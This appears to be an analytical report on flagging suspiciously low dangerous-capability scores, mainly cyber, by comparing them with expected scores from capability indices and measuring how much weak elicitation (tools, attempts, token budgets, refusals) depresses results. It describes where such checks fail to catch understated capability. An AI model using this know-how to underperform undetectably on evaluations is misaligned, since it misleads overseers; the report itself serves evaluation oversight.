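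This is stronger evidence of forecasting ability than cross-validation on randomly chosen scores. The evidence is limited for agent tasks, though, because one or two held-out models are too few to estimate the typical error.

The method could suit a cyber test that draws heavily on programming, but it needs more data than the ECI does. Ruan and colleagues were missing less than 1% of the scores in their table, whereas the ECI can be calculated with many scores missing. Estimating three weights and a constant from a dozen published scores would also leave little information about the margin of error. A single index is safer until more models have taken the test. The number required may be manageable, since in one analysis by Ruan and colleagues, 12 carefully chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47.

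### From an index value to a residual

To use the ECI for a dangerous-capability test, an analyst can take the models' capabilities as given and estimate only the test's difficulty and slope. The analyst first collects a calibration set of models that have both an ECI value and a properly elicited score on the test, then converts each score to a logit and fits a straight line to the logits as a function of ECI. The line's value at the new model's ECI is the expected logit, which σ converts back to a percentage. The calibration set has to exclude the new model, because a low score from it would pull the line down and make that score look less anomalous.

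Some scores need adjusting first. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives about 25%, so a score of 40% is a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect result, and the analyst would enter it as 20%. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% also need adjusting because they have no finite logit. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) fitted a similar capability scale to measure how fast AI prices fall, and changed such scores to 0.1% and 99.9%.

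The residual is the reported score minus the expected score, with both written as logits. A reported score of 90% where 95% was expected gives a residual of about −0.75, and so does a reported score of 50% where 68% was expected. The first gap looks small in percentage points, but it means the model fails twice as many tasks as expected.

For cybersecurity, Epoch AI already publishes something close to a residual. Its Cyber ECI combines cyber benchmarks, many of them outside the general index, and uses the same scale as the general ECI. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a Cyber ECI of 150 does about as well on cyber tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 150. That 5-point shortfall covers several tests, whereas a flag concerns one score in one developer's report.

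### The margin of error

Models of equal general capability can get very different scores even when the same organisation tests them in the same way. Epoch AI runs a mock mathematics competition, the OTIS Mock AIME, with a consistent set-up. Three of the models it tested had ECI values between 138.57 and 138.59, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73%, o3-mini 64% and Claude Opus 4.1 40%, each in one particular version or setting. An expected score is therefore of little use without a prediction interval, the range in which a new model's score should fall with a stated probability. Four factors determine the interval's width.

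**Model-specific scatter** comes from strengths and weaknesses that a single index doesn't capture, including those shared by one company's models. Collecting more models does not remove it.

**Error in *C*** arises because the ECI is itself an estimate. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 5 a value of 161.6, with a 90% interval from 158.9 to 164.7. The margin of about 3 points either way equals two or three months of frontier progress and implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Multiplying the standard deviation by the test's slope converts it into logits. Some models have much wider intervals, such as MiniMax-M2.7, at 138.5 to 147.9.

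**Error in the fitted curve** depends on how many models are in the calibration set and how their capabilities are spread.

**The finite number of questions** adds random error to the score. If a model would solve a share *p* of all possible questions of the same kind, the logit of its score on *n* of them has a standard deviation of roughly 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)). For a model that would solve 68%, this is 0.15 with 200 questions and 0.34 with 40.

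If the four errors are independent, their variances add up:

total variance = scatter² + (*α* × error in *C*)² + curve error² + 1/(*np*(1 − *p*)).

The distances between the calibration models and the fitted line already include some luck with questions and some error in those models' ECI values. An analyst who uses the spread of those distances as the scatter and then adds the other errors in full will count some of the same error twice and get an interval that is too wide.

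Charts often show a shaded band around a fitted curve, which is narrower than a prediction interval because it answers a different question. The band shows how uncertain the average score is for models at a given level of capability. For a straight line fitted to *n* models whose distances from it have a standard deviation of *s*, the standard deviation of the band at capability *C* is

*s*√(1/*n* + (*C* − *C̄*)² / Σ(*Cᵢ* − *C̄*)²),

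where *C̄* is the average capability in the calibration set and *Cᵢ* are the individual values. For a new model, there is an additional 1 under the square root, which represents the new model's own distance from the line. With 20 calibration models, the band at the average capability has a standard deviation of 0.22*s*, while a single new score has one of 1.02*s*. More calibration models would shrink the first figure almost to nothing, but the second would never fall below *s*.

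Epoch AI shades 90% confidence intervals for expected performance in its chart of benchmark scores against the ECI. Using these intervals as the cut-off would flag many models that are only slightly unusual. The second term under the root grows as a model's general capability gets further from the calibration set's average. A newly released frontier model is often more capable than every model in the set, so its expected score is among the least certain.

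### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer reports its model's score on a cyber test of 200 tasks. The model has an ECI of 155. An analyst has used 20 other models to estimate that the test has a difficulty of 150 on the ECI scale and a slope of 0.15 per ECI point. The expected logit is 0.15 × (155 − 150) = 0.75, which converts to an expected score of 68%.

| Source of error | Assumption | Standard deviation in logits |
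|---|---|---|
| Model-specific scatter | Remaining scatter after removal of the other errors | 0.32 |
| Error in *C* | 1.7 ECI points, multiplied by the slope of 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Fitted curve | 20 calibration models, with the new model slightly above their average | 0.11 |
| Number of questions | 200 tasks | 0.15 |
| Total | Square root of the summed squares | 0.45 |

The analyst flags a score if it falls in the lowest 5% of what a properly tested model would get. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. The cut-off is therefore 0.75 − 1.645 × 0.45 = 0.01, which corresponds to a score of about 50%.

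Suppose the developer reports 55%. The logit is 0.20 and the residual is −0.55, or 1.2 standard deviations below the expected score. The report passes, although the score is 13 points lower than expected. A reported score of 40% has a logit of −0.41 and a residual of −1.16, or 2.6 standard deviations below the expected score. The analyst flags that report and asks the developer how it ran the test.

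The multiplier of 1.645 is correct only if the residuals are normally distributed and the analyst knows their spread exactly. With only 20 calibration models, the multiplier should be about 1.73, which moves the cut-off to 49%. Normality is harder to check. Ho and colleagues found that the residuals in their data looked roughly normal and passed one statistical test of normality, but failed three others. With a large calibration set, the analyst could avoid assuming normality by setting the cut-off below 95% of the observed residuals.

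### Whether 0.45 is realistic

Zhu's paper contains a figure that seems to match the invented total almost exactly, a residual standard deviation of 0.449. Its scale needs checking, because the paper is mainly about prices. The figure comes from the part that estimates capability, where Zhu fitted 4,605 benchmark scores with the equation

logit(score) = *a*(*θ* − *d*) + *ε*.

Here *θ* is a model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is its slope, as in Ho and colleagues' equation. The residual is *ε*. The figure of 0.449 is the standard deviation of *ε* in logits of the score, the same unit as in the example.

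Zhu's residuals contain the scatter between models, the luck with questions and any differences in how testers ran the benchmarks. Unlike the total, they do not include the full error in *C* or in the curve that comes with predicting a new score. In the example, scatter and luck together come to 0.35. Replacing that 0.35 with 0.449 and keeping the other two errors raises the total to 0.53 and lowers the cut-off to 47%.

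Even 0.449 may be too low. Zhu's fit has roughly 900 adjustable numbers, so its curves are closer to the data they were fitted to than they would be to new scores. The usual correction would raise 0.449 to about 0.50 and lower the cut-off to 45%. Zhu also had to assume the same spread for all 64 benchmarks, because separate estimates failed for those with few scores. A particular cyber or biology test could have much more spread than the average benchmark, or less.

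Two rough comparisons give a similar range. Near an expected score of 68%, the average cross-validation error of 10 points in Ho and colleagues' data equals about 0.45 logits. That average includes many scores near 0 or 100%, where errors in points are small, so errors in the middle of the scale are probably larger. In the mathematics competition, eight model versions or settings with ECI values between 138.0 and 138.6 had scores from 36% to 73%. The standard deviation of their logits is 0.53.

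A total between 0.45 and 0.6 therefore seems plausible for ordinary benchmarks. Both verdicts in the example hold throughout that range, and the report of 40% would go unflagged only if the total exceeded 0.70. The verdict on a report between about 44% and 50% depends on which estimate of the spread the analyst uses.

The spacing of the capability scale adds uncertainty that none of these figures includes. Zhu refitted his scale without six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, because they showed signs consistent with leakage into training data. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But the distances between models changed enough to reduce his estimate of the yearly fall in prices from 0.89 to 0.38 on a logarithmic scale, under the method that takes the capability estimates at face value. An expected score also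 depends on these distances. If the calibration set includes models both less and more capable than the new one, refitting the test's curve to the revised scale should offset much of the change. For a model more capable than any in the set, two indices that rank every model in the same order could still give different expected scores.

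## Can training compute or release date do the predicting?

An index such as the ECI requires scores on several benchmarks, and the developer whose report is being checked may have supplied some of those scores. Training compute and release date require no tests of the new model, so weak testing cannot distort them, but they are worse predictors. Compute is hard to find out for the newest closed models and no longer tracks their ability closely. Release date works only while progress is steady, and progress in cybersecurity sped up sharply in 2026.

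### Six methods and their errors

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting a benchmark score. Two predict the score directly from training compute or release date with an S-curve. The other four first predict the model's general capability from compute or date with a straight line, then predict the score from general capability with an S-curve. Pimpale and colleagues measured general capability either by the first principal component of the model's benchmark scores or by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

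Two models trained with equal compute may not be equally good, because developers often train small models, which are cheap to run, on more data than would be efficient. Pimpale and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that should be enough to train an equally good model, according to a published formula.

The comparison covered 38 models and six general benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. This is closer to real forecasting than the cross-validation by Ho and colleagues, which sometimes used newer models to predict older ones.

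Across all models, predictions from the principal component had a typical error of 6.8 percentage points. The error was 8.0 points with the Chatbot Arena rating, 10.2 with compute and 14.6 with release date. Release date did worst, presumably because weak and strong models come out in the same month.

The order changed when Pimpale and colleagues tested the complete methods on frontier models alone. The table gives the typical errors.

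| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

The two methods with the smallest errors both start from release date. Pimpale and colleagues speculate that the date reflects both growth in compute and improvements in training methods. The comparison includes few frontier models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the differences between the better methods may be due to chance.

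An error of 8 points would be small enough for the four-step check, but it applies only to frontier models. The paper counts a model as frontier by release date if no earlier model outscored it, so whether a new model qualifies depends on the same score the check is meant to test. A leading model that was under-elicited would score too low to qualify, as would a small, cheap model. An analyst who predicts from the release date therefore needs other evidence that the model is a leading one, and the obvious evidence is its general benchmark scores.

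### Why compute has become a weak input

Pimpale and colleagues left training compute out of their later forecasts of AI agents' scores because developers no longer publish it for most frontier models. Outsiders can estimate it, but even an exact figure would now predict a model's ability less well than it once did.

GPT-5 is the clearest case against predicting scores from training compute. Earlier GPT models were each about a hundred times larger than the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. But Epoch AI argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. GPT-5 still did better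 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, whereas a curve that rises with compute would have put its expected score below GPT-4.5's.

Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New post-training techniques then let developers cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, pre-training spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training spending stays at $2 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold reduction a rough estimate that varies by benchmark. If it is approximately right, an analyst using a compute curve fitted to older models would predict far too low a score for a newer one, and could fail to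 flag a model that had been weakly tested.

Compute can also predict scores that are too high. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the compute of the largest training runs grew fivefold each year, so some of the largest models were not among the best. Epoch AI mentions Llama 4 Behemoth, which did not clearly outperform rival companies' best models. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. A compute-based check would probably have flagged a low coding score from GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI had a strong incentive to get a high one.

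It is unclear which computation should count as training compute. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run, not the experiments that lead up to it. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, the small model benefits from computation that its own training run doesn't include.

Scores also depend on how much computation a model uses during the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, ran seven models on two simulated cyberattacks in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. Each tenfold increase in that computation improved performance by roughly the same amount, and AISI saw no plateau. A model with a single training-compute figure can therefore have many scores, depending on how much computation the tester allows.

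Some of this may change, since Epoch AI expected in 2025 that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with more compute than GPT-4.5 once it had learned to apply the new techniques on a larger scale. Compute also remains useful inside a company that trains several sizes of model by the same method and knows how much compute each one used. Even there, it may predict an average across many tests better than the score on a single test. David Owen, whose 2024 work Pimpale and colleagues cite, could use compute to forecast aggregate performance on a large collection of tasks, but not performance on individual tasks.

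### How a forecast from release dates turned out

For their agent forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted the best Chatbot Arena rating from the date, then predicted the benchmark score from that rating. The cautious version used 17 models they tested in one simple harness. A second version added the best publicly reported results, so it reflects stronger elicitation.

On the 40 exercises of Cybench, the forecast scores for January 2026 were 55% with weak elicitation and 66% with strong elicitation. With strong elicitation, the best model was expected to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

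The result came at the early edge of that interval. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, reports that the model solved all 35 exercises Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic left out five other exercises for technical reasons, but the model would have scored 87.5% even if it had failed all five. Interpolating between the forecasts for January and December gives an expected score of roughly 75% for April. If a developer with an equally capable model had reported 75% that month, a check based on this forecast would not have flagged the report.

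Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because they fitted them mostly to models whose gains came from pre-training, just as developers were beginning to train models to reason at length before answering. Their intervals were also wide. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, the interval for when models would match human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033. That width reflects real uncertainty, but almost no reported score would fall outside such an interval.

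### The cyber jump of 2026

Cybench is a single test, and the best models were already scoring close to its maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks in its Cyber-ECI, which is a better measure for a date-based prediction. Epoch AI took the scores from system cards, public leaderboards, research papers and published charts. The benchmarks include AISI's simulated networks and several sets of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known software weakness.

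Epoch AI had to adjust some of the scores. For example, ExploitGym tests whether a model can use 898 real vulnerabilities to run code of an attacker's choice, but its creators estimated that only 60 to 70% of the vulnerabilities allow this. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, so a raw score of 30% counts as 46%.

The benchmarks also differ in how they treat repeated attempts. Most count one attempt per task, but SCONE-Bench, a test on flawed financial contracts, gives credit if any of eight attempts succeeds. The ECI method can handle this difference because it gives each benchmark its own difficulty, and extra attempts make a benchmark easier. However, all models on a given benchmark must get the same number of attempts in a similar set-up. When OpenAI rebuilt one of its capture-the-flag tests, Epoch AI kept the old and new results separate.

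The leading models' Cyber-ECI values had risen linearly with release date since early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached a level that the trend would have reached about 7 months later (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend (interval: 1 to 5 months).

These figures describe the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April. An earlier version was about as capable as GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI thinks this explains some of the public disagreement over whether the model was special. An analyst who calculates an expected score for one version and compares it with a report on another could find or miss a shortfall just because the versions differ.

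The jump was also clear in only one part of cyber capability, exploiting known weaknesses. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark that tests whether models can find new weaknesses in source code. Anthropic's partners reported far more vulnerabilities after they got the model, but they also had up to $100 million of free usage to search for them.

A lead of 7 months is large enough to hide serious under-elicitation. Suppose cyber capability had been rising at the pace of the general index, where 3 points correspond to two or three months. Mythos Preview would then have been 7 to 10 points above the trend. With the slope from the earlier worked example, 0.15 logits per point, the model could have scored 74 to 82% on a test where the trend implied 50%. If its developer had reported only 55%, the score would still have been above the trend.

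Refitting the trend after the jump creates the reverse problem. If Mythos Preview set the standard for April 2026, GPT-5.5 would look about 4 months behind, even though it was ahead of the earlier trend. An analyst might then flag OpenAI's report because Anthropic had made unusual progress. An analyst who has only the dates and scores can't tell a real advance in one field from a measurement problem.

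### AISI's revised doubling times

AISI had to change its measurements for the same reason. It estimates a time horizon like METR's, but for cyber tasks and at a success rate of 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which understates what the newest models can do but keeps results comparable over time.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, a figure the UK government published in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, as AISI later explained in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The revision more than doubles the result expected after a year. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow to 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

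Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends, even though the February estimate of the doubling time had looked solid. It had stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and METR's software tasks implied 4.2 months. AISI could not say whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, partly because the two models succeeded on nearly all of its longest tasks. Leaving out one model at a time only tests whether a past trend depends on a few points, so a trend that passes this test may still be about to break.

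Later results were also high. On CyScenarioBench, one of the tests in the Cyber-ECI, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, the company that built the test. A reported score of 35% for GPT-6 Astra would have looked like ordinary progress.

Another AISI forecast failed in December 2026, this one a judgement rather than a fitted curve. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the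 models' cyber safeguards were off, so refusals would not have held the scores down. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI now sees no evidence that the acceleration since April will slow.

A general capability index can account for some jumps that release date can't. If a model is better at everything than its release date would suggest, its index is higher, and so is its expected cyber score. The index misses only the part of the jump that is specific to cyber skills. Mythos Preview seems to have been ahead of the trend in general capability too, at least by Anthropic's measurements.

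### Anthropic's slope ratio

Those measurements come from a method Anthropic introduced with Mythos Preview to detect departures from its own trend. Anthropic adapted the ECI by adding its own benchmarks, most of them private, to Epoch AI's public data. The resulting index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Its values are not comparable with those of the public ECI, and outsiders cannot recalculate them.

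Anthropic plots the index against time for its own models, keeping only those that improved on all their predecessors. It chooses one model as a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the period before it and another to the period after. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. If the index rose by 10 points a year before the breakpoint and 25 points a year after it, the ratio would be 2.5.

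For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried each of the three preceding models as the breakpoint and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The range is wide because the later line is fitted to very few models, so a single strong release can dominate it. Mythos Preview's index value is also uncertain because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model at that level, and Anthropic says a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could change the result. Anthropic also recalculated the index as of each earlier release to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time.

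Anthropic designed the ratio to help detect whether AI was speeding up its own development. Its safety framework sets a threshold at which AI would roughly double the pace of progress. A ratio near 1 means general capability isn't accelerating, so AI is unlikely to be speeding it up and Anthropic could rule the threshold out. A high ratio is only a reason to investigate, because more staff, more computing power or a good idea could also raise the ratio.

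Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. It interviewed the people behind the gains, who attributed them to human research without significant help from AI. It also surveyed technical staff, who reported that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress. It acknowledges that the interviews are its most direct evidence but the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the research is sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more detail.

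The slope ratio would not reveal weak testing. If the new model were under-elicited on the benchmarks, its index value would be lower and the later slope flatter, so acceleration would look smaller than it was. The ratio also compares Anthropic's models only with one another, so testing every model equally weakly could leave the ratio almost unchanged.

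## How far does weak elicitation lower a score?

A check based on expected scores can catch weak testing only if weak testing lowers a model's score by more than the ordinary scatter. If the scatter is 0.45 to 0.6 logits, the range that seemed plausible for ordinary benchmarks, the cut-off lies 0.74 to 0.99 logits below the expected score. In two well-known cases from 2024, published scores rose by several times that amount within months, mostly because of better elicitation. Researchers later compared two ways of testing the same model, and the results were more varied. Extra attempts and larger budgets usually added less than 1 logit, but giving a model tools or stopping it from refusing could add 3 or more.

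### Project Naptime

Two parts of Meta's CyberSecEval 2 test whether a model can exploit flaws in small programs. In the buffer overflow tests, the model must make a program print a result it could never print in normal use. In the advanced memory corruption tests, it must make the program crash. Meta gave each model the source code and asked for a single answer in a fixed format, with no written reasoning. All the models did badly, and Meta concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

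Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, published results that June from a different set-up called Naptime. It let a model reason at length, run the program, observe the result and try again for up to 16 steps, and it checked every solution automatically. The main reported scores rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows and from 0.24 to 0.76 on memory corruption, but each rise reflects several changes combined.

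On buffer overflows, Glazunov and Brand tested the same model as Meta, GPT-4 Turbo. With Meta's prompt, it scored 0.02 in one attempt, slightly below Meta's 0.05, and 0.20 in twenty attempts. The extra attempts earned only partial credit, mostly for answers that happened to have the right length. With Naptime, it scored 0.71 in one attempt, 4.8 logits above 0.02. Better elicitation therefore explains most of the gain, and repeated attempts raised the score to 1.00. Even 0.99 would be 7.5 logits above Meta's 0.05.

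The memory corruption result is less clear because Glazunov and Brand changed what counted as a success by adding software that detects crashes more reliably. They also found that some tasks had an unintended easy solution, and reran the test without it. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's gain on both versions.

| Set-up | Score on original tasks | Gain in logits | Score on corrected tasks | Gain in logits |
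|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 0.16 | – | 0.12 | – |
| With better crash detection | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.9 |
| With Naptime as well | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| With twenty attempts as well | 0.76 | 1.7 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

Naptime made little difference in a single attempt, and on the corrected tasks two of the four models did slightly worse with it. It mainly increased the gain from repeated attempts. On the original tasks, twenty attempts added 0.4 logits with Meta's prompt and 1.7 with Naptime.

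The headline baseline of 0.24 doesn't match GPT-4 Turbo's 0.16 and may be another model's score. Naptime changed the reasoning, the tools and the number of steps at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The prompt's wording may also matter a great deal. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the model to look for a vulnerability, Gemini 1.5 Flash's buffer overflow score in twenty attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72, an increase of 2.0 logits.

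Nothing here suggests that Meta wanted low scores. It used the same prompt for other companies' models and published enough detail for a competitor to repeat the test.

### InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag exercises at high-school level. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 exercises, or 30%. In September, a paper on an agent called EnIGMA reported 72 of 100. In December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported 81 of 85, or 95%. The score rose by 1.8 logits between the first and second reports, and by 2.1 between the second and third.

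Several test conditions changed between studies. Turtayev and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the newer o1-preview for planning, and allowed five attempts. They also left out 15 exercises, mostly because these needed internet resources that were no longer available. If EnIGMA had failed all 15, its 72 successes would be 85% of the remaining exercises, so leaving them out could explain up to 13 of the last 23 percentage points of improvement.

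Their own experiments allow a fairer comparison. With an agent close to the benchmark's original one, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 exercises in one attempt and 43 in ten, a gain of 0.8 logits. They then had the model reason before each command and plan its approach, and gave it more turns, a fuller record of its earlier actions and more preinstalled software. With these changes, GPT-4o solved 79 of the same exercises in five attempts, 2.6 logits above its earlier ten-attempt score. Using o1-preview for the planning added only two more exercises.

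Part of the 2.6 logits may not reflect better elicitation of hacking skill. Turtayev and colleagues improved their agent over several weeks on the same exercises they scored it on. They also suspect that some of the exercises were in the GPT models' training data, because an agent occasionally submitted the answer to a different exercise. An experiment to test this was inconclusive.

The 29% that Google DeepMind reported for its own model isn't evidence that it meant to hide the model's ability either. GPT-4 had scored only 40% when the benchmark's creators tested it. Google DeepMind also reported that its agents often included the right action among their options but didn't rank it first. A company trying to hide its model's ability would have had little reason to publish that.

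The four-step check would probably have missed both cases at the time, because the calibration models, which would have supplied the expected scores, were weakly tested too. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.05 was not unusual among models that had all received Meta's restrictive prompt, and Gemini 1.0's 29% was only 0.5 logits below GPT-4's 40%. A large elicitation gap produces a large residual only if testers elicited the calibration models better than the new one.

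### Larger budgets

Recent studies isolate the effect of a budget more cleanly. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) ran models on Cybench with a limit of $2.10 per attempt at each exercise, then rescored the same runs, counting only successes that cost $0.80 or less. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 55.6% under the lower limit and 74.4% under the higher one, a gain of 0.8 logits. DeepSeek v4 Flash gained 0.7 logits. GPT-5.5 gained 0.4, rising from 91.5% to 94.0%, because it solved most exercises within the lower limit.

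AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. If that added 8 percentage points to a score near 50%, the score would rise by about 0.3 logits. AISI also gives a hypothetical example of a model that improves from 5% to 30%, a gain of 2.1 logits. At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

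The effect is larger for long tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model's 80% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when its budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, that sixfold increase equals about a year of progress.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 runs with a limit of 100 million tokens. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported no completed runs. Counting partial progress gives a fuller measure, since Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Its performance was still improving at the 100 million limit, so these figures may be too low.

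Budgets matter less on some other tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared typical testing budgets with much larger ones. The larger budgets added about 12 points (roughly 0.5 logits) on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They added less than 1.5 points on two software engineering tests, where typical budgets are already large, and almost nothing on a medical test.

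Newer models also make better use of a large token budget. AISI found that the trend in cyber time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If an analyst takes the calibration scores from small-budget tests, the expected score for a new model will be too low, and a weakly tested model may look normal. The analyst therefore needs to know each test's budget, but 69% of the 61 evaluation reports, leaderboards and papers that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit.

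### Attempts, tools and refusals

In Turtayev and colleagues' baseline tests, GPT-4 solved 47% of the InterCode-CTF exercises in one attempt and 62% within ten, a gain of 0.6 logits. It would have solved nearly all of them within ten attempts if it had a 47% chance on every exercise each time, but many exercises were beyond it however often it tried.

McFadyen and colleagues found gains of a similar size when they let a model submit several answers during one run. The extra answers raised scores by 6 to 17 points over the first answer alone on five general benchmarks, or about 0.3 to 0.8 logits. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 9 points when the model got no feedback and 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right. "Multiple attempts" may therefore refer to quite different tests in different reports.

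Extra attempts can occasionally matter much more. They raised Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research ability, mentioned earlier, by 2.7 logits.

Tools can have a larger effect, although the clearest recent figures come from a defensive test. Kassianik and colleagues asked six models to investigate simulated attacks in a company's security logs, first with tools and then without. Removing the tools lowered scores by 1.0 to 3.4 logits. This is an extreme comparison because the models couldn't read the logs without tools and had to rely on their training. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 77%, perhaps because the public questions were in its training data, while Claude Fable 5 scored 20%.

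Further training can also raise a score without any change to the test. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), training on hacking exercises raised a small open-weight model's score on another capture-the-flag benchmark from 2.0% to 7.7%, a gain of 1.4 logits. Giving the original model a second attempt added only 0.4 logits.

Refusals produced the largest recent difference. In Kassianik and colleagues' first Cybench test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 of 117 attempts and scored 9.4%. After OpenAI verified the testers' account, it scored 87.2%, an increase of 4.2 logits. The comparison was not controlled, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two dates. The score of a related model, GPT-5.6 Luna, fell by 7 points over the same period. Refusals affect outside testers more than OpenAI, which has committed to testing versions that almost never refuse.

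### Outside testers and developers

The most relevant comparison for the check would be between a developer's score and an outsider's score for the same model on the same test, but no clean example seems to be public. One reason may be that evaluators use different tasks and scoring rules. According to Epoch AI's compilation of cyber benchmarks, OpenAI counts a capture-the-flag exercise as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds and allows 16 attempts on its simulated networks, while AISI reports the average result of single attempts on its own tasks. Turtayev and colleagues write that their results contradict the low cyber ability described in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, but they used a different test.

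The two versions of Mythos Preview also complicate such comparisons. AISI first reported that the model could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network. Epoch AI notes that AISI later reported success in 3 of 10 attempts, but with the newer version.

### Which shortfalls would stand out

The table lists the gain from each type of change, calculated from the scores above.

| Change | Test | Gain in logits |
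|---|---|---|
| Interactive agent instead of a single written answer | Buffer overflows, GPT-4 Turbo | 4.8 |
| Interactive agent instead of a single written answer | Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Better agent | InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o | 2.6 |
| Access to tools | Defensive investigation, six models | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Ten attempts instead of one | InterCode-CTF, two models | 0.6 to 0.8 |
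| Twenty attempts instead of one | Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo with Naptime | 1.0 to 1.7 |
| Several answers in one run | Five general benchmarks | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Spending limit of $2.10 instead of $0.80 | Cybench, three models | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Larger token budget | FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam | about 0.5 |
| Larger token budget | Software engineering and medicine | less than 0.1 |
| Further training | Capture-the-flag exercises, one small model | 1.4 |
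| Fewer refusals | Cybench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.2 |

Most shortfalls from a tight budget or too few attempts would be too small to trigger a flag. In the earlier example, with an expected score of 68% and a cut-off of 50%, a loss of 0.7 logits would leave a typical model at 51%, and the report would pass. A loss of 2 logits, which missing tools or a poor agent can cause, would leave it at 22%, and the report would be flagged. The imaginary developer B, who reported 22% where 60% was expected, had a shortfall of 1.7 logits. Models also score above or below the curve for other reasons, so a loss equal to the gap between the expected score and the cut-off would trigger a flag only about half the time.

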